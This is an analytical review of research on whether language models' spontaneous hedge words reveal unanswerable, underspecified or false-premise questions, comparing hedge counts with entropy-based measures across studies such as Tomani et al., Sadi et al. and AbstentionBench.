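| Hedge count | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.92 | 4.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.47 | 0.47 | 6.96 | 6.62 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.50 | 0.46 | 4.63 | 4.20 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.59 | 0.44 | 11.2 | 10.6 |

Hedging's score fell by only 0.03 in each version of the model. In the RLHF model, all three statistical measures fell just below 0.5, so they ranked wrongly answered questions as slightly more uncertain than unanswerable ones. The study's caption describes a slight increase for unanswerable questions, but its figures show a decrease in every case except the base model's negative log-likelihood.

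Semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.60 in the main test to 0.47, no better than chance, when the only answerable questions included were those the model got wrong. Its modest success in the main test therefore came from the questions the model answered correctly. The AUROC for all answerable questions is an average of the AUROCs for the correctly and wrongly answered ones, weighted by the number of each. If the RLHF model got half of the answerable questions wrong, semantic entropy must have scored about 0.73 against the correctly answered half to reach 0.60 overall. By the same reasoning, hedging would have scored 0.78 against the correctly answered half and 0.72 against the rest, so it worked in both cases.

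This is the study's best evidence that hedging reflects something about unanswerable questions beyond their difficulty. The team concluded that language models can tell unanswerable questions from ones they answer wrongly, but express the difference through hedge words rather than probabilities.

The semantic entropy scores call for some caution, however. Under the standard formula, the score cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of sampled replies, so an average of 6.96 nats would take more than 1,000 samples per question. The team must have calculated it another way, perhaps with the equal-weight formula printed in the paper. The predictive entropies also look odd. Predictive entropy is an average of negative log-likelihoods, so it should be similar in size to the negative log-likelihood of one reply, but the first averaged 4.63 and the second 11.2. The two figures may come from replies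 of different lengths, or one may include an adjustment that the formulas omit. A standard implementation of either entropy could have done better or worse against hedging.

### Right against wrong answers

The ranking reversed when Tomani and colleagues used the same measures to find wrong answers to ordinary questions. They used five datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SciQA (scientific questions), CoQA (questions about a given passage), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take some unstated reasoning) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The AUROCs below are for the RLHF model and measure how well each score ranked wrong answers above right ones.

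| Dataset | Hedge count | Semantic entropy | Predictive entropy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| SciQA | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| CoQA | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| StrategyQA | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Hedging averaged 0.53, barely better than guessing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found a similar 0.56 for unprompted hedging. On CoQA, Llama 2 hedged slightly more when it was right than when it was wrong.

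Semantic entropy and predictive entropy both averaged 0.69, and the negative log-likelihood of a single reply averaged 0.67, so the extra samples that the entropies require helped little on average. They helped most on factual questions. On TriviaQA, the RLHF model's accuracy was 84.4 percent when it answered everything. It rose to 86.0 percent when the team discarded the 5 percent of replies with the highest semantic entropy, and to 92.6 percent when they discarded a quarter. On the mathematics problems, semantic entropy did worse than chance.

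The study also tested whether uncertainty could reveal harmful replies to malicious requests. The statistical measures again generally worked better than hedging in the RLHF models.

The reversal makes sense if Llama 2 gives varying guesses about facts without hedging, but gives consistent, cautious replies to open questions. To catch both kinds of failure, a developer would need both kinds of measure.

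### How much of the hedging came from RLHF

Tomani and colleagues say that RLHF improves hedging as a signal, and the AUROCs support this, rising from 0.69 to 0.75 in the main test and from 0.66 to 0.72 in the harder one. But RLHF increased the average number of hedges by only 9 or 10 percent, from 4.41 to 4.79 on unanswerable questions and from 1.75 to 1.92 on wrongly answered ones. The base model already used about two and a half times as many hedges on unanswerable questions as on wrongly answered ones, so most of the difference was there before any human feedback.

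If the averages barely moved, the AUROC must have risen because the spread of counts around them changed. Under the normal approximation, the combined spread of the two groups would have fallen from about 6.4 hedges to 4.9. One possible reason is that a base model may continue past the end of its answer and add hedges unrelated to the question. The team also found that the RLHF model used a wider variety of hedge words.

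*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by contrast, traces overconfidence in language models to RLHF and reports that the people who judge replies are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. The two findings are compatible. Judges may dislike a hesitant answer about a date but accept a cautious one about life on other planets, and training on their preferences would then remove hedges from factual replies and leave them in speculative ones. This would also fit the finding that hedging is poor at detecting wrong answers.

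It is also doubtful that RLHF itself caused the difference. Developers usually train a base model on example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, before they use human feedback, so comparing a base model with a finished chat model measures the combined effect of both stages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, tested models on questions with false premises or invented concepts. The base versions of Llama 2 declined about 7 percent of these, and the RLHF versions declined 25 to 31 percent. But Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 with supervised fine-tuning and no RLHF, declined 28 to 33 percent. Yin and colleagues had seen a similar result on SelfAware with first-generation Llama models, where a fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters outscored a base model with 65 billion.

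Tomani and colleagues used Vicuna in their safety experiment but not on SelfAware, where it could have separated the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of the later training on human preferences. Kirichenko and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later compared versions of another model, Tülu 3, from successive stages of training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during both stages, so the gain on Llama 2 is best read as an effect of chat training as a whole.

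### What the filter caught

The study's main result is for a filter that withholds any reply with too many hedges. At one threshold, which is about five hedges under the normal approximation, the filter caught about half of the unanswerable questions and wrongly withheld the replies to 10 percent of the answerable ones. On all of SelfAware, it would withhold about 516 replies to unanswerable questions and 234 to answerable ones. False refusals would make up a larger share of the withheld replies where unanswerable questions are less common.

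In their abstract, Tomani and colleagues describe this as avoiding 50 percent of hallucinations. The experiment does not establish that, because replies were labeled by the kind of question asked, and nobody checked whether they were hallucinated. If the model replied that it is unclear whether we are alone in the universe, and the filter withheld that reply, it counted as an avoided hallucination even though the model had not made anything up.

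The difference could be large. Suppose a model declines 30 of 100 unanswerable questions and invents answers to the other 70, and the filter withholds 50 of the 100 replies. If those 50 include all 30 replies that declined to answer, the filter has stopped only 20 of the 70 invented answers, or 29 percent. If they include none of the 30, it has stopped 50, or 71 percent. The AUROC and the headline figure would be the same in both cases.

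A rate of 30 percent is realistic for Llama 2, at least on the false premises and invented concepts that Liu and colleagues used. They also read models' replies to answerable questions and found that, unless told to hedge, the models rarely did so except when refusing outright. If that holds for SelfAware, the filter mostly caught outright refusals, and the true figure is nearer the lower end of the range.

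Even that range treats every reply that did not decline as an invention. About half of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are matters of taste or philosophy, and a useful reply to one may set out several views with suitable caution. Someone who asks whether it is better to explore space or the deep sea probably wants such a reply, but the filter would withhold it and the study would count this as a success.

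How often a model declines to answer rather than inventing an answer may also vary with its size. *My Answer is C* (2024) gave Llama 2's chat models survey questions about people's opinions. The smallest model refused more than half of them, and the largest refused fewer than 10 percent. Tomani and colleagues found that the gap in hedging between answerable and unanswerable questions was similar at every size. That gap could come from refusals in a small model and from cautious answers in a large one, so a filter based on hedging would catch different kinds of response in each.

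Later researchers have judged the reply itself. Kirichenko and colleagues had a second language model label whether each reply abstained, and its labels matched human ones 88 percent of the time. They left SelfAware out of their benchmark because it mixes several kinds of question without labelling them. *Abstain-R1* (2026) still uses SelfAware, and reports the share of its unanswerable questions to which a model responds with a refusal or an expression of uncertainty. This measure is closer to what matters to a user, but it leaves out the answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

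### Longer replies contain more hedges

Tomani and colleagues did not adjust their counts for length. If Llama 2 hedged at the same rate per word on every question, its replies to unanswerable questions would have to be 2.9 times as long as its other replies to give the averages of 4.79 and 1.67. This is quite possible, since open questions tend to get longer replies than factual ones.

Some or all of the 0.75 could therefore reflect length. The simplest check would have been to use the number of words in each reply as a fifth measure. If word count alone had reached 0.75, the hedge list would have been unnecessary. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, included a length baseline when they compared ways to detect wrong answers. Length did surprisingly well when they judged correctness by word overlap with a reference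 answer, but came last when a language model judged it instead.

Their explanation is that reply length affected both the uncertainty scores and the errors in the correctness labels. They prove that such a shared influence biases AUROC, whereas random labelling errors only pull it towards 0.5. The proof does not apply directly to the main SelfAware test, because annotators labelled the questions before any model replied, so reply length could not affect the labels. In that test, length is an alternative explanation for a real difference between the replies.

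Reply length is a possible confound in the test on right and wrong answers. Tomani and colleagues counted a reply as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it, so a long reply that mentions several candidates is more likely to pass. They checked this rule against human judgments of 200 replies from each of two datasets. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 85.0 percent under the rule and 87.5 percent according to the human judges. On SciQA, the figures were 65.0 and 77.0 percent, so the rule must have misclassified at least 12 percent of the replies. If longer replies both contain more hedges and pass more easily, hedging will seem more strongly associated with correct answers than it is. Hedging's average of 0.53 may therefore be slightly too low.

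The same rule determined which SelfAware questions counted as wrongly answered. Some of those answers were probably right, which would make the harder test a little easier than intended.

### One model family, one question at a time

All the SelfAware results come from Llama 2. Its three sizes share a developer and much of their training, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that a model from another company would hedge on the same questions. Developers make different choices about how their chat models should sound, and those choices directly affect how often a model hedges.

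In the SelfAware test, the team put each question to the model on its own and scored a single reply, so this test did not involve dialogue either, despite the name "in-dialogue uncertainty". In a conversation, a user might push back or ask a follow-up question that relies on an earlier mistake. The model might also express its doubt once, early on, and then stop hedging, in which case a count for each reply would miss the doubt in later replies. The experiment does not show how the signal behaves in such cases.

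### Comparing signals on the same questions

The study's main strength is that it tested every measure on the same questions and the same models, so hedging cannot have beaten semantic entropy because of an easier question set. On ordinary questions, semantic entropy did better. This suggests that hedging is not simply a better or worse version of entropy, because it should then have come out ahead on both tasks or behind on both.

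This comparison ranks the signals for one particular contrast, and a signal's score depends heavily on which questions are contrasted. Semantic entropy scored 0.60 when the unanswerable questions were compared with all the answerable ones, but 0.47 when the same unanswerable questions were compared with only the wrongly answered ones. The ranking could be different on a set such as CREPE, where the answerable and unanswerable questions come from the same forum.

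The comparison also can't show why a signal works. Hedging might reflect some recognition by the model that it has no answer, or only the cautious way people write about philosophy. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* gives the example "Do you like to go to the mountains?", which SelfAware labels unanswerable regardless of how much information the model has about mountains. Hedging's 0.75 is also lower than the 0.87 that a simple classifier reached using only the words of the question. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare questions matched in topic and style, hold reply length constant, and check which replies contain an invented answer.

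## Spontaneous hedging in later models

Llama 2 came out in 2023, and developers have since changed how they train chat models. No published study appears to have repeated Tomani and colleagues' hedge count on unanswerable questions with a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the signal persists in newer models.

Later research offers partial evidence. Some researchers tested whether hedging predicts wrong answers, a task at which Llama 2's hedges did little better than guessing. Others tested whether a model hedges more when its answers to the same question vary. Only two teams reported hedging on flawed questions, where Llama 2's hedges had worked best.

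### The same question with a name removed

*Wrong with Confidence*, published in November 2026 by Sadi and colleagues at Metropolitan University in Bangladesh, comes closest to a retest. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B from Google, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, Qwen3-Next from Alibaba and Nemotron 3 Super from Nvidia. They preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before scoring any replies.

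They took 142 factual questions and wrote a second version of each that left out the person or thing it was about. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The two versions share a topic and a style, unlike SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions.

The models answered 98.3 percent of the complete questions. When the referent was missing, they asked for clarification or declined 33.7 percent of the time, and otherwise they guessed. The guesses were wrong 52.0 percent of the time, compared with 39.1 percent for answers to complete questions.

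Two raters judged how doubtful the answers sounded. They called an answer "hedged" if it used words or phrases such as "might" or "I think", and "assertive" if it used words such as "definitely". They called everything in between "qualified", including plain statements and answers with words such as "likely" or "generally".

By this measure, 75.3 percent of the wrong answers had no hedge, ranging from 60.8 percent for Gemma 4 to 82.5 percent for Nemotron. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7 percent) than when they were right (11.1 percent), but the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was only 0.56. Llama 2's hedges were about as uninformative, with an average AUROC of 0.53 on this task.

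The next table shows what share of answers the raters called hedged.

| | Complete question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| Wrong answers | 22.3% | 27.3% |

Removing the referent made little difference to how often the models hedged wrong answers, and the gap between 22.3 and 27.3 percent could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Hedging on right answers doubled, though from a low base. Only 27 of the 471 answers to questions without a referent named an assumed referent or pointed out that something was missing.

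Together, these shares imply that the models hedged about 22 percent of their answers to underspecified questions and 14 percent of their answers to complete ones. As a detector of underspecified questions, hedging would have an AUROC of about 0.54 among these answers, compared with the 0.75 Llama 2 reached on SelfAware.

Some of that gap probably comes from the design of the newer study. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which discourages caveats. Their raters also did not count "generally" as a hedge, although it is on Tomani and colleagues' list. Finally, 48 percent of the guesses were right, so some of the shortened questions still gave the answer away. A model has little reason to hedge when it can work out which chief the question means.

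But the paired questions also remove an advantage that hedging had on SelfAware, where the unanswerable questions were mostly about taste, philosophy and open debates. If Llama 2's hedges mainly reflected the cautious way people write about these subjects, we would expect hedging to do much worse on pairs of factual questions, as it did.

### Replies that ask for the missing name

These results depend on a late correction to the labels. The raters had originally marked many requests for clarification, such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to", as wrong answers. Both raters had made the same mistake, so their high agreement (92.5 percent) did not reveal it.

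Before the final analysis, Sadi and colleagues reviewed the 468 replies that contained language of clarification or refusal and relabelled 247 as abstentions, 238 of them replies to underspecified questions and 9 to complete ones. The only other abstentions in the results are four blank replies, so the 33.7 percent figure comes almost entirely from this relabelling. The corrected figures replace those in an earlier release of the study.

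The correction also relabelled requests for clarification and removed them from the comparison, so the low scores for hedging describe only replies in which a model committed to an answer. Because these requests often sound doubtful, counting them as wrong answers would have made hedging look better at detecting both errors and underspecified questions.

A filter for unanswerable questions would see all the replies, so the abstentions need to be included again. Based on the published shares, a filter that flags every reply declining or asking for clarification would flag 33.7 percent of the underspecified questions and 1.7 percent of the complete ones, for an AUROC of 0.66. Treating hedged answers as a weaker warning would raise the AUROC to about 0.69. Most of the information was therefore in the open requests for clarification, and hedged answers added little.

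Most of the Llama 2 replies counted as hedging may likewise have been ones that declined to answer. But a word list can miss such replies, because a model can decline by asking "Which chief do you mean?", which contains no hedging words.

Clarification alone is not enough, because the five models guessed at two-thirds of the underspecified questions. Sadi and colleagues connect this guessing to evaluations that give no credit for abstaining.

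### Hedges and the model's own consistency

Another line of research compares a model's hedges with the consistency of its answers instead of with the correct answer. A model that gives a different year each time someone asks when Einstein moved to Princeton should hedge, whichever year it names.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, gave this idea a precise form. They split a reply into its separate claims and score each claim twice. Its decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to the claim after seeing only the reply. Its confidence is the share of 20 further answers from the same model that do not contradict it. For a reply with *N* claims,

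$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\text{decisiveness}_n - \text{confidence}_n\right|.$$

Suppose a model states without hedging that Einstein moved in 1933, but 8 of the 20 further answers give other years. Decisiveness is 1 and confidence is 0.6, so faithfulness is 0.6. If the model had written "probably 1933" and a reader took that to mean a 70 percent chance, faithfulness would have been 0.9.

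To compare models fairly, Yona and colleagues give every level of confidence equal weight when averaging the scores. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 over the range from 0 to 1. A score near 0.5 therefore means that the model's wording doesn't indicate how consistent its answers are.

Yona and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, and their scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. When the prompt told them to hedge if they were uncertain, the best score was 0.70, and most stayed below 0.60. The models often hedged claims they repeated consistently and left inconsistent ones unhedged.

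Yona and colleagues' result is about short factual answers. They excluded ambiguous questions, left out replies that gave no answer, and asked for answers of at most one sentence. Their result therefore need not conflict with the nearly five hedges per reply that Llama 2 wrote for SelfAware's unanswerable questions. Llama 2's hedging was also uninformative for short factual answers.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona et al., 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Many replies contained no hedges, and average decisiveness was close to 1 even when the models were very inconsistent. With the best simple instruction to express uncertainty for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. More elaborate prompts, which told models to reflect on their own confidence, raised scores further.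 Because these prompted hedges are not spontaneous, the gains provide little evidence about in-dialogue uncertainty.

On SelfAware, one of the ten datasets, the models scored between 0.40 and 0.61 without special instructions. Each score combines answerable and unanswerable questions, so it does not show whether the models hedged more on the unanswerable ones.

A faithfulness score cannot show whether hedging marks unanswerable questions. A model that answers "Einstein preferred black" every time gets a perfect 1 because it is fully decisive and fully consistent. A model that always answers that nobody can know which stock will do best also gets a 1, even though this is a good answer and the Einstein one is invented. Poor faithfulness scores are therefore evidence that models seldom hedge when their answers vary, but not that hedging fails to mark unanswerable questions.

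### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

A model might use hedges consistently but in its own way, for example by writing "perhaps" whenever it is about 80 percent confident. People would misread the word, but a filter tuned to that model could still use it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this possibility on 11 datasets and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

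For each model and dataset, they averaged the model's confidence across all sentences containing a given phrase, again measuring confidence by consistency across repeated answers. They then used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrase. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 for new sentences from the same dataset and 0.26 for those from a different one. All 13 models showed the same pattern, though the gap was smaller for some, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.08 and 0.12).

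Most of the models ranked phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of the agreement came from "no hedge", which Liu and Cohan had included as one of the phrases. When they removed it, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It stayed at about 0.78 for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

In these models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is usually more stable than which hedge it contains. This favors simply counting hedges over weighting "possibly" and "probably" differently. It also means that a developer who tunes a filter on trivia questions cannot assume that the same phrases will express the same confidence in replies about medicine.

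The models in this study were instructed to hedge when uncertain, so their hedging was not spontaneous. Hedging phrases that a model uses unprompted may be more or less stable than instructed ones.

### Accuracy for each kind of hedge

Pham Van and Tran (2026) report in *Don't Pick a Winner* how often an answer is right when it comes with a particular hedge. Their system answers questions using retrieved facts and the model's own knowledge, which may disagree. They tested it on 675 questions, each with four versions of the retrieved facts, some of them missing or false. The table shows how often the model's statement of its own knowledge was right, with the number of replies in brackets.

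| Wording of the reply | Qwen3.5-35B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% (626) | 70.9% (1,025) |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% (120) | 51.2% (484) |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% (99) | 30.0% (237) |
| No such wording | 58.7% (1,758) | 61.1% (712) |

Accuracy falls steadily as the wording becomes more doubtful, which looks much better than the results for spontaneous hedging. But here a separate program, trained for the purpose, estimated how likely each remembered fact was to be true. The system turned the estimate into a phrase such as "I believe" and told the model to match it. The table therefore shows that a model's words can carry useful information about accuracy when something reliable determines which words it uses.

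Even so, a filter based on these hedges would miss most errors. If it flagged every reply with "I believe" or a weaker phrase, then by the table's figures it would catch about 14 percent of Qwen's wrong answers and flag 5 percent of its right ones, for an AUROC of roughly 0.55. For Llama, it would catch 41 percent of the wrong answers and flag 22 percent of the right ones, for an AUROC of about 0.60. The filter does worse on Qwen mainly because two-thirds of Qwen's replies contained neither a hedge nor a claim of confidence, despite the instructions.

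### Word counts on impossible pictures

The second study of hedging on flawed questions, *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025), used 300 images of things that do not exist, such as a horse with mechanical parts, and posed five unanswerable questions about each. One question was what the mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery running. The study tested four models that accept images, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked them to justify each answer in one line.

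Saadat and colleagues then counted words in the justifications. Among the words they considered confident, "is" appeared 2,033 times, "are" 739 times and "shows" 142 times. Among the hedges, "suggests" appeared 222 times, "could" 166 times and "likely" 123 times. They conclude that the models express high certainty even when a question has no answer.

The counts do not support that conclusion. "Is" and "are" are among the most common words in English, and they also appear in sentences that reject a question. One of the models' justifications was "The premise of the question is nonsensical", and this method counts the "is" in it as a sign of overconfidence. "Shows" and "suggests" are a fairer comparison because they have similar roles in a sentence, and "suggests", the hedge, is more common than "shows".

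The larger problem is that the study has no word counts for answerable questions. Llama 2's hedge count was informative only because its replies to answerable questions contained far fewer hedges. Saadat and colleagues gave the models 1,000 answerable questions about ordinary photographs, but used them only to measure false refusals.

### Hedges in the reasoning trace

Many recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace can contain doubts that don't appear in the reply. For example, a model might write "maybe 1932, let me check that" in its trace and then answer "1933" without hedging.

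Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, developed a score that compares the doubts in a trace with the signs that the model went on to check them. If a trace contains *h* hedges, such as "maybe" or "not sure", and *v* phrases that indicate checking, such as "let me check" or "substitute back", the hedge-to-verify ratio is

$$\text{HVR} = \frac{h}{v + 1}.$$

Adding 1 to the number of checks prevents division by zero when a trace contains none. A trace with four hedges scores 2 if it has one check and 0.5 if it has seven. The second score is lower because the model appears to have dealt with its doubts. A trace with no hedges scores 0, however many checks it contains.

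Models differ in how they express doubt, so the method builds a separate dictionary for each one:

1. Several language models each list words that express doubt and words that express checking, five times over. The method keeps the words that recur in most lists and for most models.
2. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together, helps to discard the words that fit least well with the rest. The ten best words of each kind become the seeds.
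3. The method takes 90 traces from the model under study and finds every phrase of one to three words that occurs in at least nine of them.
4. It compares each phrase *g* with the average position of the checking seeds, $c_{\text{verify}}$, and of the doubt seeds, $c_{\text{hedge}}$:

$$\Delta(g) = \cos(g, c_{\text{verify}}) - \cos(g, c_{\text{hedge}}).$$

The cosine is close to 1 when two meanings are similar. The method adds phrases with a clearly positive difference to the checking dictionary and those with a clearly negative difference to the hedge dictionary, and discards the rest. Nobody has to label the 90 answers as right or wrong, but the researchers set the cut-offs separately for each model.

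Pandey and colleagues tested the ratio on seven models: two sizes of Qwen3, two of GPT OSS, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from three multiple-choice sets on graduate-level science, logical puzzles and academic subjects. The AUROCs below measure how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the seven models and three sets.

| Score | AUROC | Samples per question |
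|---|---|---|
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.75 | 1 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.75 | 1 |
| Length of the trace | 0.70 | 1 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 10 |
| Ratio and stated confidence together | 0.79 | 1 |

The ratio matched semantic entropy with about a tenth of the compute. It also beat trace length by about 0.05, so it seems to reflect more than models' tendency to write longer traces for harder questions.

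Of the 5,455 traces, 1,384 (about a quarter) contained no hedges, and 96.1 percent of those led to the right answer. Accuracy on all the questions was about 80 percent, which implies roughly 75 percent for the traces with hedges.

Pandey and colleagues examined the 54 apparent errors among the unhedged traces and judged only 8 to be real mistakes by the model. They attributed the others to wrong answer keys, mismatched formats and ambiguous questions, and so raised their accuracy estimate from 96.1 to 99.4 percent. But they describe no similar check of the answers marked right, some of which could have been lucky guesses or matches with a faulty key, so the original figure is safer.

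The share of unhedged traces ranged from 53.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini produced only seven such traces, four of which led to the right answer. Part of the variation may arise because the Claude, Grok and Gemini traces were summaries prepared by the companies, which can leave out doubts that were in the original. A change in how a company writes its summaries could change the score without any change in the model's reasoning.

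Hedging in the trace reached an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.56 for hedging in the final replies that Sadi and colleagues studied. In Pham Van and Tran's system, replies with neither a hedge nor a claim of confidence were right only about 60 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and questions, but it suggests that traces contain useful doubts that the replies omit.

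Work on token probabilities supports the same conclusion. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) asked two versions of a Qwen model whether particular objects appeared in photographs. In the version that answered directly, entropy over the answer tokens detected false claims that an object was present with an AUROC of 0.90. In the version that reasoned first, this fell to 0.49, while entropy over the reasoning trace reached 0.65. Singal suggests that the trace settles the answer in advance, so the model assigns a high probability to whatever answer the trace has reached. A second reasoning model, from the GLM family, did not show this drop. The Qwen results also rest on few errors, 34 in the version that reasoned first.

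None of this shows that hedges in a trace can reveal an unanswerable question, because every question Pandey and colleagues used had a right answer among its options. The traces "Einstein died in 1955, so he never owned an iPhone" and "Einstein liked simple things, so black" contain no hedges, so both score 0. The ratio would rate them as equally trustworthy, even though the first corrects a false premise and the second invents an answer.

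Multiple choice may also change how a model responds to an unanswerable question. In the experiment with impossible pictures, GPT-4.1 abstained on 79 percent of the questions about fictional and mythological characters when it had no answer options. It abstained on only 14 percent when it had four wrong options and a fifth for abstaining.

### The missing retest

The table shows what each team tried to detect and how it measured hedging. "Requested" means the researchers told the models to hedge.

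| Study | Target | Measure of hedging | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadi and colleagues | Wrong answers | Raters' judgment of the reply | AUROC 0.56 |
| Sadi and colleagues | Underspecified questions | Raters' judgment of the reply | 27.3% of wrong answers hedged, against 22.3% for complete questions |
| Saadat and colleagues | Unanswerable questions about images | Raw word counts | No comparison with answerable questions |
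| Yona and colleagues | The model's own inconsistency | Judge model's score | No spontaneous hedges |
| Liu and colleagues, *MetaFaith* | The model's own inconsistency | Judge model's score | Faithfulness of 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions to hedge |
| Liu and Cohan | The model's own inconsistency | Individual phrases, requested | Meanings shift between tasks |
| Pham Van and Tran | Wrong answers | Individual phrases, requested | Accuracy falls as wording becomes more doubtful |
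| Pandey and colleagues | Wrong answers | Hedges and checks in the trace | AUROC 0.75 |

The evidence is fairly consistent that newer models, like Llama 2, seldom hedge their wrong answers in the final reply. The one careful study of unanswerable questions covers only those with a missing referent. No team has measured spontaneous hedging in recent models on the questions of taste and open debate that dominate SelfAware, or on questions with false presuppositions.

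Wagner comes closest to testing hedging on false presuppositions, but measured five models' confidence in their answers on CREPE instead of their hedges. Classifiers trained on these measures detected false presuppositions with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58. Asking a model directly whether a question was sound also helped little. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and those with false presuppositions 0.84. Hedging could still do better, as it did on SelfAware when statistical measures failed, but Wagner's results give no reason to expect that.

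A rough retest on opinion questions could use existing replies. Sadi and colleagues also put 100 such questions to their five models, in complete and shortened forms, and have released all the replies. They report that 67.8 percent of the replies to the complete versions were balanced, but give no separate figures for hedging. Counting the hedges in the 500 replies to complete opinion questions and the 710 replies to complete factual questions, and adjusting for reply length, would come close to SelfAware's contrast between open and factual questions.

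## Benchmarks of false presuppositions and unanswerable questions

A model that doesn't notice a false presupposition has no reason to hedge about it. If asked what color of iPhone Einstein preferred, a model that accepts the premise will probably name a color as confidently as it would name the year he moved to Princeton. Several benchmarks measure how often models go along with flawed questions. Their results limit how well hedging can detect such questions, although the benchmarks don't count hedges.

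Suppose that a model accepts a share *f* of the flawed questions, and that its replies to these contain about as many hedges as its replies to sound questions. Hedging is then no better than guessing on that share. If *A* is the AUROC for the flawed questions that the model does challenge, the AUROC for all of them is

$$\text{AUROC} = (1 - f)\,A + \tfrac{1}{2} f.$$

If a model accepts a fraction *f* of false presuppositions, its overall AUROC cannot exceed 1 − *f*/2, even if hedging separates the remaining questions perfectly (*A* = 1). For a model that accepts 40 percent, the maximum is 0.80. If *A* is 0.75, as it was for Llama 2 on SelfAware, the same model's overall AUROC is 0.65.

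### What counts as abstaining

To build *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 datasets in depth and kept 17. They made three more from existing tests of mathematics and science by deleting everything before the final question. A problem about a baker who makes 40 loaves and sells 25 would become "How many loaves are left?" The 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions, some of which are answerable, so the benchmark can also detect false refusals.

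A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each reply abstains. Refusals, hedges and corrections can all count as abstaining. For the question "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", the judge is told to accept both an apology for being unable to help and the reply that leopards don't have wings. For a question whose answer changes over time, an approximate answer with a disclaimer also counts.

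This makes the abstention rate a poor guide to hedging. The table shows two invented models that each answer 100 unanswerable questions.

| Replies | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with hedges | 60 | 5 |
| Corrections without hedges | 5 | 60 |
| Refusals without hedges | 5 | 5 |
| Flat answers | 30 | 30 |
| Abstention rate | 70% | 70% |
| Replies that a hedge count can flag | 60 | 5 |

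Both models give the reader no warning 30 times. In the other cases, Model B is more helpful because it explains what is wrong with the question, but counting hedges would miss nearly all of its objections.

The count of 30 failures is also slightly uncertain. The judge's instructions define a failure as a reply that answers without "sufficiently expressing caveats or uncertainty", so a reply with a single "perhaps" could pass or fail. Three of the researchers distinguished full from partial abstention when they labelled a sample of replies, but the judge can only output yes or no.

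On human-labelled replies, the judge identified 83 percent of the abstentions, and 86 percent of the replies it flagged were abstentions. The judge also receives the dataset's label for whether the model should abstain, along with a warning that the label may be wrong. The label could bias its judgments of borderline replies towards the expected result and make models look better than they are.

### False premises and missing details

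Kirichenko and colleagues report full results by question type for only one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The results are the shares of questions on which it abstained when it should have.

| Kind of question | Abstained |
|---|---|
| Stale | 95% |
| Unclear what the user means | 82% |
| Unknown to anyone | 79% |
| Subjective | 73% |
| Missing context | 69% |
| False premise | 53% |

This model did worst on questions with false premises. By the formula above, hedging could detect them with an AUROC of at most about 0.77, compared with 0.90 for questions that nobody can answer. The actual AUROC for false premises would probably be lower, because many of the successful replies are likely to be corrections without hedging.

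Among the main models tested, Qwen 2.5 32B had the best average, at 71 percent, followed by GPT-4o at 69 percent. Results varied widely. Models were nearly perfect on a small set of questions about unsolved problems and future events, but some almost never abstained on medical questions in MediQ from which the researchers had removed the patient's details.

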